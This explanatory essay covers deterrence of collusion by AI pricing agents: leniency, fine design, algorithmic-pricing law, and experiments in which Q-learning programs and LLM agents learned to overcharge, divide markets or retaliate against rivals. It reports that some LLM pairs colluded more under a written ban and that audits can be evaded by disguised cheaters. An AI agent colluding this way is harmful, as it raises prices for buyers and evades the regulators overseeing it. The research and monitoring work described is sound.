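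| Expected penalty per period, x | Discount factor needed, no leniency | Discount factor needed, reporter escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Leniency makes the most difference at the intermediate penalties in the table. With no penalty, a reporter gains nothing from immunity, and with a penalty of 5, collusion already fails without leniency. Immunity alone therefore can't make up for a trivial fine.

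The effect of leniency for confessing depends on who qualifies for it. Suppose the fine is 20, the authority investigates in a quarter of periods, and without a confession it wins 40% of its cases. The probability of a fine is then 0.1, and the expected fine per period, x, is 2. Once an investigation opens, each agent expects to pay 8 if neither confesses. If the authority offers a reduced fine of 7 to anyone who confesses, both agents will take it. Each then expects to pay only 0.25 × 7 = 1.75 per period, and the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion falls from 0.625 to 0.61. If the authority instead gives immunity only to the first agent that confesses, both will try to confess first. Each has an even chance of succeeding, so the average fine is 10, x rises to 2.5 and the required discount factor rises to 0.67.

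Motta and Polo (2003) studied this trade-off in *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution*. A discount helps the authority win its cases but lowers the penalty firms expect when they decide whether to collude. They concluded that leniency is worthwhile for an authority with limited resources, and that firms should be able to apply after an investigation has begun. In practice, authorities reserve the largest discount for the first firm to come forward. In the European trucks cartel, MAN revealed the arrangement and avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros, while Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco got reductions that reflected how early and how fully they cooperated.

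An authority can go beyond immunity and pay the reporter. In *Divide et Impera* (2004), Giancarlo Spagnolo argued that the best program gives the first reporter the fines that the other colluders pay. Suppose two agents in the pricing example have a discount factor of 0.9 and face a detection probability of 0.1. Without leniency, the fine has to exceed 44 per period to stop collusion. It has to exceed 40 if the reporter gets immunity, and only 20 if the reporter also receives its rival's fine. With this reward, a fine above 40 would work even if the authority never inspected anyone, as long as the reporter's evidence always led to a conviction.

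If an agent's reward for reporting collusion is the whole of its rival's fine, two agents that trust each other could take turns reporting and together lose nothing, so the authority should keep a share. A reward also gives an agent a reason to accuse an innocent rival. Even so, Idowu and colleagues cite experience with US bounty schemes, mainly in financial regulation, that suggests paying informants a share of the fines can bring in many more high-quality tips.

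Evidence on whether leniency deters real cartels is harder to get, because nobody can count the cartels that remain secret. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Nathan Miller (2009) instead modeled how leniency should change the number of cartels discovered. If leniency works, discoveries should jump when it begins, as existing cartels break up, and later fall below their old level because fewer new ones form. Miller found this pattern in two decades of US cases around 1993, when the Justice Department introduced its modern leniency policy. The jump is fairly direct evidence that leniency exposes cartels, but the later fall is weaker evidence of deterrence, since discoveries would also fall if the remaining cartels had become better at hiding.

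### Penalties that hold a cartel together

An agent that starts a price war to punish an undercut loses as much as the agent it punishes. Both would earn more by forgiving the undercut and going back to high prices. If they can talk, they may well agree to do that. But an agent that expects to be forgiven has no reason not to undercut, so the collusion fails.

A fine for talking can solve this problem for them. McCutcheon (1997), in *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?*, argued that firms may benefit from a law that makes it costly, but not very costly, to meet and discuss prices. Take two agents with a discount factor of 0.8 that punish an undercut with two periods of competition. This is enough to deter undercutting, because the punishment costs 5 × (0.8 + 0.64) = 7.2 and the undercut gains only 5. Cancelling the punishment would save each agent 5 + 4 = 9, while starting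 the collusion in the first place is worth 25 to each. Assume that they have to meet both to start colluding and to cancel a punishment, and that the only penalty is an expected fine on each agent per meeting:

- With a fine of 2, they always cancel the punishment. An undercutter gains 5 and pays 2 a period later, so neither can trust the other.
- With a fine of 12, the first meeting is worth its cost, but no later meeting to cancel a punishment would be. The threat is credible and the high prices last.
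- With a fine of 30, they never meet.

Raising the fine from 2 to 12 would therefore make the cartel stable. McCutcheon offered this as an explanation for the small sanctions in the original Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890.

McCutcheon's result holds only if agents must talk to coordinate and the penalty falls on each conversation. If an authority instead fines every period of high prices, a larger fine reduces the rent from collusion and makes collusion harder. The result also has little relevance to pricing software that retaliates automatically. Such software doesn't renegotiate, so its threats are credible without legal penalties. Agents that negotiate in natural language are more like the firms in McCutcheon's model.

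Leniency can go wrong in a similar way, because it lets conspirators punish one another at little cost to themselves. *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions* (Buccirossi and Spagnolo, 2006) examines one-off deals, such as bribes, in which one side has to act first. Say a company can pay an official 10 for an illegal permit that is worth 16 to the company and costs the official 4 to arrange. The fine is 20 for each side, and the chance of detection is 0.1. Without leniency, the official does best to take the money and do nothing, because the company would be fined 20 if it reported the official. The company foresees this and never pays the bribe.

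If the authority then adds a program that spares whoever reports, but cancels the permit and confiscates the bribe, a cheated company gains by reporting, because it has no permit to lose and escapes an expected fine of 2. The official would lose the bribe and pay 20, and so delivers the permit. Once the company has the permit, it keeps quiet, because reporting would cost it 16. The program therefore makes possible a crime that the parties couldn't previously trust each other to commit. This happens only if leniency is moderate. If the authority paid more than 14 for a report, the company would report even after receiving the permit, so the official would refuse the deal.

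The same threat can deter the pricing agents from undercutting. The required discount factor of 0.7 at x = 2 assumed that the undercutter reports first. If the rival reports first and the fine is 20, the undercutter loses its entire profit of 20 for that period, whereas colluding would have earned it 13. Undercutting is then worse than colluding, however impatient the agent is. With leniency, the rival has an incentive to report, since this spares it an expected fine of 2. The outcome depends on who reports first, so an authority that wants cartels to break up should let agents report at the moment of the price cut.

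*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments with human subjects in which fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that formed. Prices rose because members punished undercutters by reporting the cartel, even though they were fined too. Adding leniency deterred more cartels but made the remaining ones more stable. Prices fell to the competitive level only when the experimenters paid people to report. A penalty should therefore be judged by the prices that remaining cartels charge as well as by the number of cartels.

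### High prices without an agreement

These calculations assume that the authority can fine agents for keeping prices high. Under US antitrust law, it generally can only if the agents agreed to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts read all three words as requiring some form of agreement. Agents can sustain high prices through the threat of a price war without any agreement, because each only has to watch what the other charges and respond. Economists call this tacit collusion. Sivachandran and Paleja cite simulations in which learning agents arrived at it without communicating, and a study that found higher margins in German gasoline duopolies where both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing. If two agents reach high prices this way, their expected penalty is zero however large the statutory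 fine is, and a discount factor of 0.5 is still enough to sustain those prices.

Courts insist on an agreement because they don't want to punish companies for independent business decisions. In August 2025 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the dismissal of a suit by hotel guests against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software (*Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*). The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software's recommendations. The court held that without such an agreement, even consciously parallel conduct, in which each firm watches its competitors and adapts, does not violate Section 1.

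The Third Circuit reached a different result in July 2026, in a suit by guests against Atlantic City casino-hotels that used software from the same vendor, Cendyn. It still required an agreement and held that parallel prices alone don't prove one, but it found that the guests had alleged enough to infer one. The guests, who still have to prove their allegations, say the hotels fed current, non-public prices and occupancy figures into the software and accepted its recommendations 90% of the time. They also say that in 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) argues that the two rulings are largely compatible, because the Las Vegas guests never alleged that the software used one hotel's confidential data to set another's prices.

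The hotels' prices can't settle whether they had an agreement. Courts often look for signs that a company acted against its own interest, such as keeping prices high while its rooms stand empty. But an agent that keeps its price high to avoid a price war behaves exactly like one that promised to keep it high. The Third Circuit acknowledged this for markets with few sellers, where such conduct may reflect only how easily competitors can watch one another. The guests could also point to the shared software and the confidential data, but two companies that each train their own agent on public prices would leave no such evidence.

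California has gone further than most jurisdictions, but not far enough to reach that case. Since January 1, 2026, the California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) has made it unlawful to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce someone into adopting its recommended price. The definition covers any method used by two or more persons that relies on competitor data to influence a price, including publicly available data, according to Alston & Bird (2025). The law also makes it easier to bring a case, since plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. A June 2025 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Cartwright Act* (2025), would have reached companies that knew or should have known they were taking part in a price-fixing scheme, but the legislature left that out of the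 final text. Because the law requires conspiracy or coercion, Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) suggests that it may not extend the range of violations much in practice.

A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California's Monopolization Act Passes Go* (2026). The Senate committee also described an alternative maximum of twice the gain or loss, if that is larger. A fine of twice the gain satisfies the deterrence condition only if the probability of detection is at least 0.5. Victims can also sue for three times their losses. If every detected violation led to both penalties, and buyers lost what sellers gained, the total would be five times the gain, and a detection probability of 0.2 would be enough. A larger multiple does not deter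 tacit collusion, because the probability of a sanction is zero.

From January 1, 2027, California's COMPETE Act will also cover monopolization by a single company. It applies only to companies with "substantial market power", and only public prosecutors can enforce its provisions on single companies. Two mid-sized sellers whose agents have learned not to undercut each other might not have enough market power to be covered.

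Federal enforcers have focused on the data that pricing software uses. Their proposed judgment against Willow Bridge, a large apartment manager that used the rent-setting software RealPage, would bar the company from using tools that base recommendations on non-public, competitively sensitive information. Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* reports that the restriction also covers the company's own software. A rule like this can break up a shared pricing hub, but it wouldn't affect the two agents in the running example, which need only each other's public prices.

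A law aimed at tacit collusion could instead target the retaliation that sustains it. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, under their assumptions, any agent enforcing collusion through punishment must behave measurably differently after a rival's undercut than after cooperation. Their measure of this difference runs from 0, for an agent that always competes, to 1, for one that holds its price high until its rival undercuts it. An inspector with access to the software could test it by simulating a rival's price cut. The difficulty is that ordinary competitors also respond to undercuts, as when a seller cuts its price to keep its customers after a rival's sale.

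Online marketplaces have more freedom than courts because they can write their own rules about what sellers' agents may do. Idowu and colleagues propose that a platform grant immunity to the first agent that abandons a detected collusive pattern and hands over its logs. This would extend leniency to agents that never made an agreement. However, while a cartel member can hand over emails and meeting notes, the logs of an agent that learned to collude by trial and error may contain little more than prices the platform already has.

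## What happened when colluding AI agents were fined

The pricing agents in the running example collude by assumption. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple learning programs can learn to collude on their own. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table estimating what each price will earn in the long run, given last period's prices. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the estimate for the price it chose once it sees its profit. The programs could not communicate, and each learned only from its own profit.

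Sivachandran and Paleja repeated the experiment 20 times. Prices settled at about 1.82, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.93 under monopoly. On a collusion index that runs from 0 for competitive profits to 1 for monopoly profits, the programs scored 0.88. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both returned to the high price within a few periods.

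Those programs trained for millions of periods, whereas a language model can start setting prices at once. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment by Sara Fish and colleagues in which GPT-4 set prices for two rival firms over 300 periods. The prompts asked for long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but prices still rose above the competitive level. They rose close to the monopoly level when the prompt warned against actions that "undermine profitability", and less when it pointed out that a lower price usually sells more.

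### Dividing a market under three sets of rules

The largest test of fines on such agents is the Institutional AI experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. It used a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms each made two products, and collusion meant dividing the market so that each firm took one product.

The experiment copied an earlier one by Lin and colleagues (2024). In that experiment, each product's price is 100 minus half its total output. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product differs between the firms. Under competition, each firm would make about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Lin's agents often settled at about 80 units of the cheaper product and 5 of the other.

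Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues sorted runs into severity tiers by how far each of two measures, specialization and concentration, exceeded its value under competition. Specialization is how unevenly a firm splits its output between the products (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product. A split of 80 and 5 falls in the severe tier, with specialization about 220% above the competitive value and concentration about 65% above.

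| Tier | Specialization above competitive value | Concentration above competitive value | No rule | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | up to 25% | up to 15% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Moderate | over 25% | over 15% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Strong | over 75% | over 50% | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Severe | over 150% | over 80% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

A run qualifies for a tier if it exceeds either threshold. It also counts as strong if it exceeds 50% and 30% together, and as severe if it exceeds 100% and 50% together. The last three columns give the share of the 90 runs that fell in each tier. The runs covered six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three of a model with itself and three of two different models.

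The written ban prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored. It had little effect on average, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it. Under enforcement, a program with fixed thresholds checked every firm's output each round. The first finding against a firm brought a warning. Later findings brought fines of 35%, then 75%, then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and, as a last resort, suspension from the market. Firms that diversified for two rounds earned credits toward lower penalties. All six pairings colluded less under this system than under the written ban or no ban.

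The fines were large compared with what the firms could gain. With Lin's figures, a firm earns about 1,444 per round under competition. The most the two can earn together is 1,800 each, when each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. Collusion therefore gains each firm 356 per round, while the lowest fine, 35% of 1,800, is 630. That fine makes collusion unprofitable if a colluding firm pays it in at least 57% of rounds, and the highest fine makes it unprofitable if the firm pays in at least 20%.

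If the agents had worked this out beforehand, they would rarely have been fined, but 81 of the 90 governed runs drew some enforcement. There were 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and the first sanction typically took effect around the fifth round. That looks more like correction after the fact than deterrence. The agents also had little information with which to calculate the penalties in advance. In the published examples, the notice in each firm's prompt mentions possible financial penalties but gives a rate only if the firm is already paying one.

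A lower tier doesn't necessarily mean that buyers paid less. With Lin's figures, firms that split their output 80 and 5 sell at 57.50, which is below the competitive price of 63.33, and each earns slightly less than it would under competition. They have divided the market but produced too much to profit from it. Total profits in the experiment fell from 79,829 without rules to 66,815 under enforcement, but the fines account for part of that drop.

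### Separating the fine from the notice

Each round, every governed firm received a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover. The advice was to "diversify across commodities", which is almost exactly what the tiers measure. The written ban also prohibited specialization, so a single instruction was clearly not enough. But the enforced system added both repeated feedback and fines, and either could have caused the improvement. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention trials that varied the prominence of the fines and the timing of credits, but report no results from them. The appendices contain only prompts, sample notices and the format of the rule file.

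Garra tested the effects of warnings and penalties separately in a pricing market with two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. In one version, the prompt warned that a regulator was watching and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties, but no penalty followed. In another, the agents received no warning, and a hidden penalty reduced the profits they saw. Under the prompt that had produced the highest prices, the collusion index, here based on prices, was 0.57 with no regulator, 0.24 with the warning and 0.08 with the hidden penalty. Garra searched the agents' written plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had noticed the regulator.

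So a fine can work without a notice, by making high prices look less profitable. This evidence is only preliminary, since Garra used one model and seven runs for each combination of prompt and treatment. The regulator also knew the exact competitive price and deducted the expected penalty every period, whereas a real company would usually pay nothing and occasionally pay a lot.

Garra's penalty is a detection probability multiplied by a running total of past overcharges, and both rise with the price. Two agents that held the monopoly price would each earn 33.75 per period, compared with 22.30 under competition, but would lose about 16 to the penalty. That loss exceeds the gain from colluding, so the deterrence condition holds at the monopoly price. At a price of 1.65, about 40% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, each would earn about 29 and lose about 2, so a moderate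 overcharge is still profitable. The agents nevertheless ended near 1.51, closer to the competitive price than the penalty alone required. With so few runs, it is hard to say why.

Fines had much less effect in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). Its experiment used the same kind of market with a small DeepSeek reasoning model, and another copy of the model, acting as a "Warden", could impose fines. The index, here based on profits, fell from 0.44 to 0.39, a change well within the margin of error. The fines came to a few percent of profits. Garra's penalties also averaged only about 5% of profits by the end, but they would have taken nearly half the profits of a pair that held the monopoly price. The average fine is therefore a poor measure of deterrence unless one also knows how steeply fines rise with the overcharge.

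In the same experiment, telling the agents to avoid collusion lowered the profit index to 0.19 but raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90. The agents became worse at making money while buyers paid more, so the profit index alone would misleadingly suggest an improvement.

### Two firms, fined from the start

Almost all of these results come from markets with two sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that theory and laboratory experiments both find collusion harder to sustain with more firms. Research cited in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) finds that adding sellers also reduces collusion among language models, though not steadily. In the model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience (have different discount factors), because the less patient one has more reason to undercut. Mixing models from different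 companies made no clear difference in the Institutional AI experiment, but those agents may have been similarly patient.

A market of two identical agents therefore favors collusion, and a fine that works there might be larger than necessary elsewhere. But detection could be harder with more sellers, which the Institutional AI experiment did not test. Garra added a third seller, which drew its price at random from a narrow band around the competitive price for two firms. With no penalty, the two language models' prices fell below the competitive benchmark for the new market. Adding a seller may sometimes do more than a fine, although a regulator can't always find another seller.

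Timing is another limit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues enforced their rules from the first round, and *Sticky Collusion* points out that such interventions act on collusion while it is forming. Authorities often intervene later. As with the fake hotel reviews, a penalty that keeps a new market lawful may be too small to change one where violations are already normal.

### Penalizing retaliation instead of high prices

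Fining high prices requires some idea of what the competitive price would be. Sivachandran and Paleja instead penalize the threats that keep prices high. They define collusion as one of Abreu's simple penal codes that contains real punishments and leaves some third party worse off than competition would. Their method, CURB, changes how the agents learn. It subtracts from each agent's reward

λ × (the difference between its behavior after an undercut and its behavior after cooperation),

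where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the difference is their 0-to-1 measure of retaliation. An agent that always competes loses nothing, while one that threatens a price war loses the full λ every period, even while prices are high and nobody is undercutting.

A fine on high prices has to take almost all the extra profit from colluding before very patient agents stop. Removing the threat of retaliation stops collusion however patient the agents are, because an agent in the running game then gains 5 by undercutting and loses nothing later.

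Sivachandran and Paleja prove that if λ is large enough and learning settles on a simple penal code, that code contains no punishments. An agent that still retaliated could instead behave after an undercut as it does after cooperation. This would save it the penalty, and a large enough λ makes that saving greater than any profit it could lose. Because the proof allows for the worst possible loss, the λ it requires is very large. For the pricing agents with a discount factor of 0.9, it is roughly 50 per period, ten times the collusive rent.

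The theorem covers only two agents, and it doesn't guarantee competitive prices. An agent that always charges the monopoly price never retaliates, so it is never penalized. Its rival would gain by undercutting it, but a learning program that has rarely tried this may not discover that. CURB therefore feeds each agent made-up experiences in which it undercuts its rival and the rival doesn't respond. Sivachandran and Paleja call this belief injection, and have no proof that it works.

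In the pricing market, the penalty and the invented experiences together reduced the collusion index from 0.88 to 0.003 at a λ of 0.2, with monopoly profit scaled to 1. At the same λ, the penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone hardly reduced it. A λ of 0.05 did almost nothing. Profits in this market vary by about one monopoly profit, so the theorem requires a λ of at least 1, but the experiments succeeded with much smaller values. With three agents, bringing the index near zero took a λ of 0.5. CURB also worked in a Cournot market, and it substantially reduced collusion among agents that used neural networks instead of tables.

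To check that the penalty had removed the threat, Sivachandran and Paleja again forced one agent to cut its price. When the agents had been trained with a λ of 0.5 and no invented experiences, the rival did not change its price.

CURB changes training, so a developer could adopt it or a regulator could require it, but a court could not apply it to a finished product. Penalizing outcomes during training can also work. Idowu and colleagues describe simulated Q-learning platforms that lost reward whenever their price exceeded the market average. Collusion fell toward zero as that penalty grew. Nobody needs to know the competitive price to apply this rule, but two platforms that charged exactly the same high price would never trigger it.

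### Whether the threats are strong enough

Penalizing retaliation makes sense only if retaliation sustains the collusion, and an agent might respond to an undercut too weakly to make undercutting unprofitable. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, tested this in a trading game. Two agents each had to sell 100 units of the same asset within ten periods, and every sale pushed the price down for both. They would do best together by selling at an even pace, but each could gain by selling early, before the other's sales lowered the price. The agents learned separately, with no shared reward. In all ten trained pairs, both agents had lower trading costs than in the Nash equilibrium, but higher costs than if both had sold at an even pace.

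Koulouris and Campajola then looked for a profitable way to break the pattern. They trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the usual selling schedule, and it learned to do better than the schedule did against itself. They then forced one member of each original pair to make the new agent's first trade. From the next period on, the other member sold faster than usual, which lowered the price while the deviating agent still had units to sell.

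To measure the punishment, the researchers ran each case again with the rival held to its normal schedule. The deviating agent gained when its rival did not respond, but in all 10,000 cases the rival's response cost it more than that gain. The 10,000 cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the simulated market had almost no random price movement and the 500 test episodes for each pair were nearly identical. In effect, the researchers tested ten pairs of agents, with each agent taking a turn as the deviator.

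The result is still direct evidence that a learned threat can outweigh the gain from deviating. But Koulouris and Campajola tested only one deviation, in the first period, and an equilibrium requires that no deviation is profitable. The punishing agent also had alternatives that would have earned it more and hurt the deviator less. Its threat therefore isn't credible by the standard of a simple penal code, because an agent free to reconsider would choose one of those alternatives. But a trained program with fixed parameters doesn't reconsider, so its rival still has reason to take the threat seriously.

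There is less evidence for language models. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) observes that prices alone can't show whether a rival would respond to a price cut. Earlier work on these models inferred punishment from correlations between the firms' prices, from what the agents wrote, or from inserting new plans into their notes. Fish and colleagues did the last of these by resetting an agent to an earlier point and adding a worry about price wars to its plans. The agent then set higher prices. This shows that fear of retaliation can keep prices up, but not that the rival would have retaliated.

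Correlations between rivals' prices can also be misleading. Garra found that the DeepSeek agents followed their rival's last price more closely under the prompt that led to lower prices. If regulators penalized agents like these for responding to each other, the penalty could fall hardest on the ones that overcharged least.

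## How to set fines when detection makes mistakes or can be evaded

In Becker's model, the cheapest way to deter risk-neutral offenders is to catch very few of them and raise the fine to match. A fine of 500 per period with a 0.01 probability of detecting collusion deters the pricing agents as well as a fine of 50 with a probability of 0.1. Becker thought political pressure to keep police spending low might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely but caught few offenders.

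Polinsky and Shavell show that this reasoning, taken to its limit, implies that the best fine is everything the offender owns. Few real fines are this large, and the survey gives several reasons why they shouldn't be. Very large fines impose heavy risks on people who dislike risk. Juries may also be less willing to convict when the punishment is severe, and if a fine ten times as large makes conviction a tenth as likely, the expected penalty stays the same. The argument is weaker still when the authority sometimes punishes the innocent, or when offenders can pay to avoid detection.

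### Fining the innocent

Let p be the chance that the authority sanctions a violator, and let q, the false-positive rate, be the chance that it sanctions a law-abiding agent by mistake. A violator expects to pay p × F and a compliant agent q × F. Violating therefore adds only the difference to an agent's expected fines, and the deterrence condition becomes

(p − q) × F ≥ g.

Suppose the gain, g, is 10. The table shows the smallest fine that deters, and what it costs an agent that obeys the law.

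| | p | q | Fine needed | Compliant agent's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scheme | 0.30 | 0.05 | 40 | 2 |
| A fifth as many audits | 0.06 | 0.01 | 200 | 2 |
| Same number of audits, worse test | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 |

Detection is equally rare in the last two rows, but compliant agents fare very differently. If the authority audits less often with the same test, it catches fewer violators and wrongly fines fewer compliant agents, so the larger fine costs a compliant agent no more on average. This is why Polinsky and Shavell find that mistakes alone don't overturn the case for maximal fines against risk-neutral agents. But if detection is rare because violators have learned to pass the test, the authority still fines compliant agents at the old rate, and each mistaken fine is 1,000. A compliant agent's expected loss is g / (p/q − 1). For a given g, it depends only on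 p/q, which is how many times likelier the authority is to sanction a violator than an innocent agent.

If lawful business earns each agent 30 per period, an agent keeps 28 in the first two rows. In the last row it loses 20, so lawful agents will leave. In principle, a subsidy could keep them in the market without weakening deterrence, as long as violators and compliant agents received the same amount. But the authority would have to pay every seller 50 so that it could fine a few of them 1,000, and it would probably do better to improve its test.

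Replacing frequent audits with larger fines can still hurt compliant agents even if their average loss stays at 2, because a 1% chance of losing 200 may hurt more than a 5% chance of losing 40. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study an institution that checks applicants' claims and penalizes those it believes are fake. They assume that the harm of a false accusation grows faster than the penalty. Under this assumption, the best penalty for society is moderate, and in their main example it doesn't depend on how much applicants gain by cheating. If cheating becomes more profitable, the institution should audit more and keep the penalty the same. An institution that doesn't bear the harm of its own false accusations will prefer the largest penalty allowed and as little detection as possible.

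Too much auditing can also drive away honest applicants. Suppose acceptance is worth 20 to an applicant, faking a claim costs 10, and anyone the institution flags loses 100. An audit rate of 0.1 deters every faker, because the expected penalty of 0.1 × 100 equals the 10 that a faker would gain. The false-positive rate doesn't affect this calculation because fakers in this model can't qualify honestly, so their alternative is not to apply, which carries no risk of being flagged. Auditing above that rate deters no additional fakers and only adds to the penalties on honest applicants. If the institution flags honest applicants a quarter as often as fakers, then above an audit rate of 0.8 they expect to lose more than 20 and stop applying.

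### High prices with an innocent cause

In the running example, high prices are the evidence of collusion, but competing agents also raise their prices when their costs go up. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) note in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* that an authority that sees only past prices will find it hard to tell such responses to market conditions from collusion.

With a detection probability of 0.1 and no mistakes, the fine for collusion had to be 50 per period. Suppose that cost increases lead the authority to mistakenly fine competing agents with probability 0.02. The fine then has to rise to 5 / (0.1 − 0.02) = 62.5, and a competing agent expects to lose 1.25 of its profit of 10. If the false-positive rate is 0.05, the fine has to be 100, and a competing agent expects to lose half its profit. Above a rate of about 0.067, a fine large enough to deter collusion makes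 a competing agent's expected fine exceed its profit.

Sellers that stay in the market may become too cautious. Polinsky and Shavell explain that when courts measure conduct imprecisely, people often take more care than the law requires, to reduce the risk of being wrongly found liable. A pricing agent might similarly avoid passing on a genuine cost increase. Buyers would benefit for a while, but a seller that can't recover its costs won't stay in business.

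More informative evidence would allow a smaller fine. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose that an authority query the pricing programs directly to find what each would charge after every combination of last period's prices. The answers show where prices would go next from any starting point. The researchers first studied a game with three possible prices and therefore nine combinations. In their example of competition, every combination leads straight to the low price. In their examples of collusion, an undercut leads first to a price war and then back to the high price, so nearly every path runs through the same punishment. An auditor can look for this bottleneck without knowing the sellers' costs or the competitive price.

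They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs and compared these maps with how much the programs profited from collusion. Three features of the maps had absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with the profit-based collusion index. This is useful, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and a correlation doesn't give the values of p and q that an authority needs to set a fine. The method also looks for punishments that end, so it can mistake agents that respond to an undercut by competing forever, like those in the running example, for agents that simply compete. Of the 28 equilibria in the three-price game that the method would class as competitive, 27 contained a hidden threat of this kind.

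### Price wars that nobody started

Colluding agents can also mistake bad luck for a violation. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that can't see how much their rivals produce. They see only the market price, which falls if someone overproduces or if demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again.

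In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows it. The firms still fight price wars when weak demand lowers prices, because if they ignored low prices, each would gain by producing more than its share.

Noise of this kind makes collusion harder. Suppose each pricing agent can judge its rival only by its own sales, and competes forever once they drop sharply. A drop follows an undercut with probability 0.9, but also occurs with probability 0.1 when nobody has undercut. Collusion then lasts ten periods on average. Compared with competition, it is worth 5 / (1 − 0.9δ) to each agent, where δ is the discount factor. An undercut gains 5 now and raises the chance of losing that value next period by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. High prices hold if

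0.8δ × 5 / (1 − 0.9δ) ≥ 5,

which requires a δ of at least 0.59, compared with 0.5 when the agents see every undercut. With an expected legal penalty of 2 per period, the requirement rises from 0.625 to 0.72. The gap between true and false alarms matters to a cartel for the same reason that p − q matters to an authority, so poor information among the sellers helps the authority while its own poor information hurts it.

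Price wars can also mislead an authority. Green and Porter showed that a market can keep switching between high prices and price wars when collusion is working as planned. Such a market may look like one where attempts to collude keep failing, and an authority that took every price war as proof of competition would miss the cartel. Cartels may not all follow this pattern, however. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports a test of the theory in which monitoring was a key factor in collusion, but permanent price wars described the behavior better than temporary ones.

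### The violation that is hardest to catch

An agent usually has several ways to break a rule, and a single fine has to deter all of them. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) works out what this requires for networks where independent providers supply services such as data storage, wireless coverage or computing. Providers post collateral, and the network's software takes some of it when they fail an audit.

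For each way of cheating, Qazi divides the provider's gain (g) by the detection gap (p − q), where p is the chance that a cheating provider fails the audit and q is the chance that an honest one does. This assumes that cheating providers disguise their work as well as they can. The "deterrence ratio" is the largest result across all profitable ways of cheating and all the conditions a provider might face, and the sanction has to be at least that large.

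Suppose honest providers fail 5% of audits. A provider that does no work gains 10 and fails 55% of the time, so the fine needed to cancel its gain is 10 / 0.5 = 20. A provider that delivers slightly substandard work gains only 2 but fails 6% of the time, so the fine needed is 2 / 0.01 = 200. A fine of 20, based only on the biggest gain, would not deter the second provider, which would pay an extra 0.2 on average for a gain of 2.

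This is a serious problem for companies that sell access to AI models, since a provider could secretly run a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. Qazi points out that when a network can only sample outputs, better imitations push the detection gap toward zero and the ratio toward infinity. If cheats fail the audit no more often than honest providers, no sanction based only on the audit result can deter them, so the audit itself has to improve.

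The ratio is Becker's condition adjusted for errors and applied to the worst case. Qazi also shows how the threat of lower future earnings can make up part of the sanction. In one example, the ratio is 20 but the network can demand collateral of only 10. It covers the rest by paying providers about 24 per period in good standing and 13.5 in the period after a failed audit. With a discount factor of 0.95, the difference of about 10.5 is worth 10 today. The lower payment can't be much smaller, because it has to cover the cost of honest work, the return on the provider's collateral, what the provider could earn elsewhere, and the collateral that honest providers lose by mistake, which averages 0.5 per period.

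A long probation can weaken deterrence if the network pays the same low rate throughout. A provider at the start of its probation has little to lose from another failure, because it would be on low pay next period anyway. With the error and discount rates in this illustration, stretching probation from one stage to five at the same pay would cut the threat to that provider by about a third. Qazi finds that a single stage with a steep drop in pay is the cheapest design.

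### Penalizing merchants on the basis of complaints

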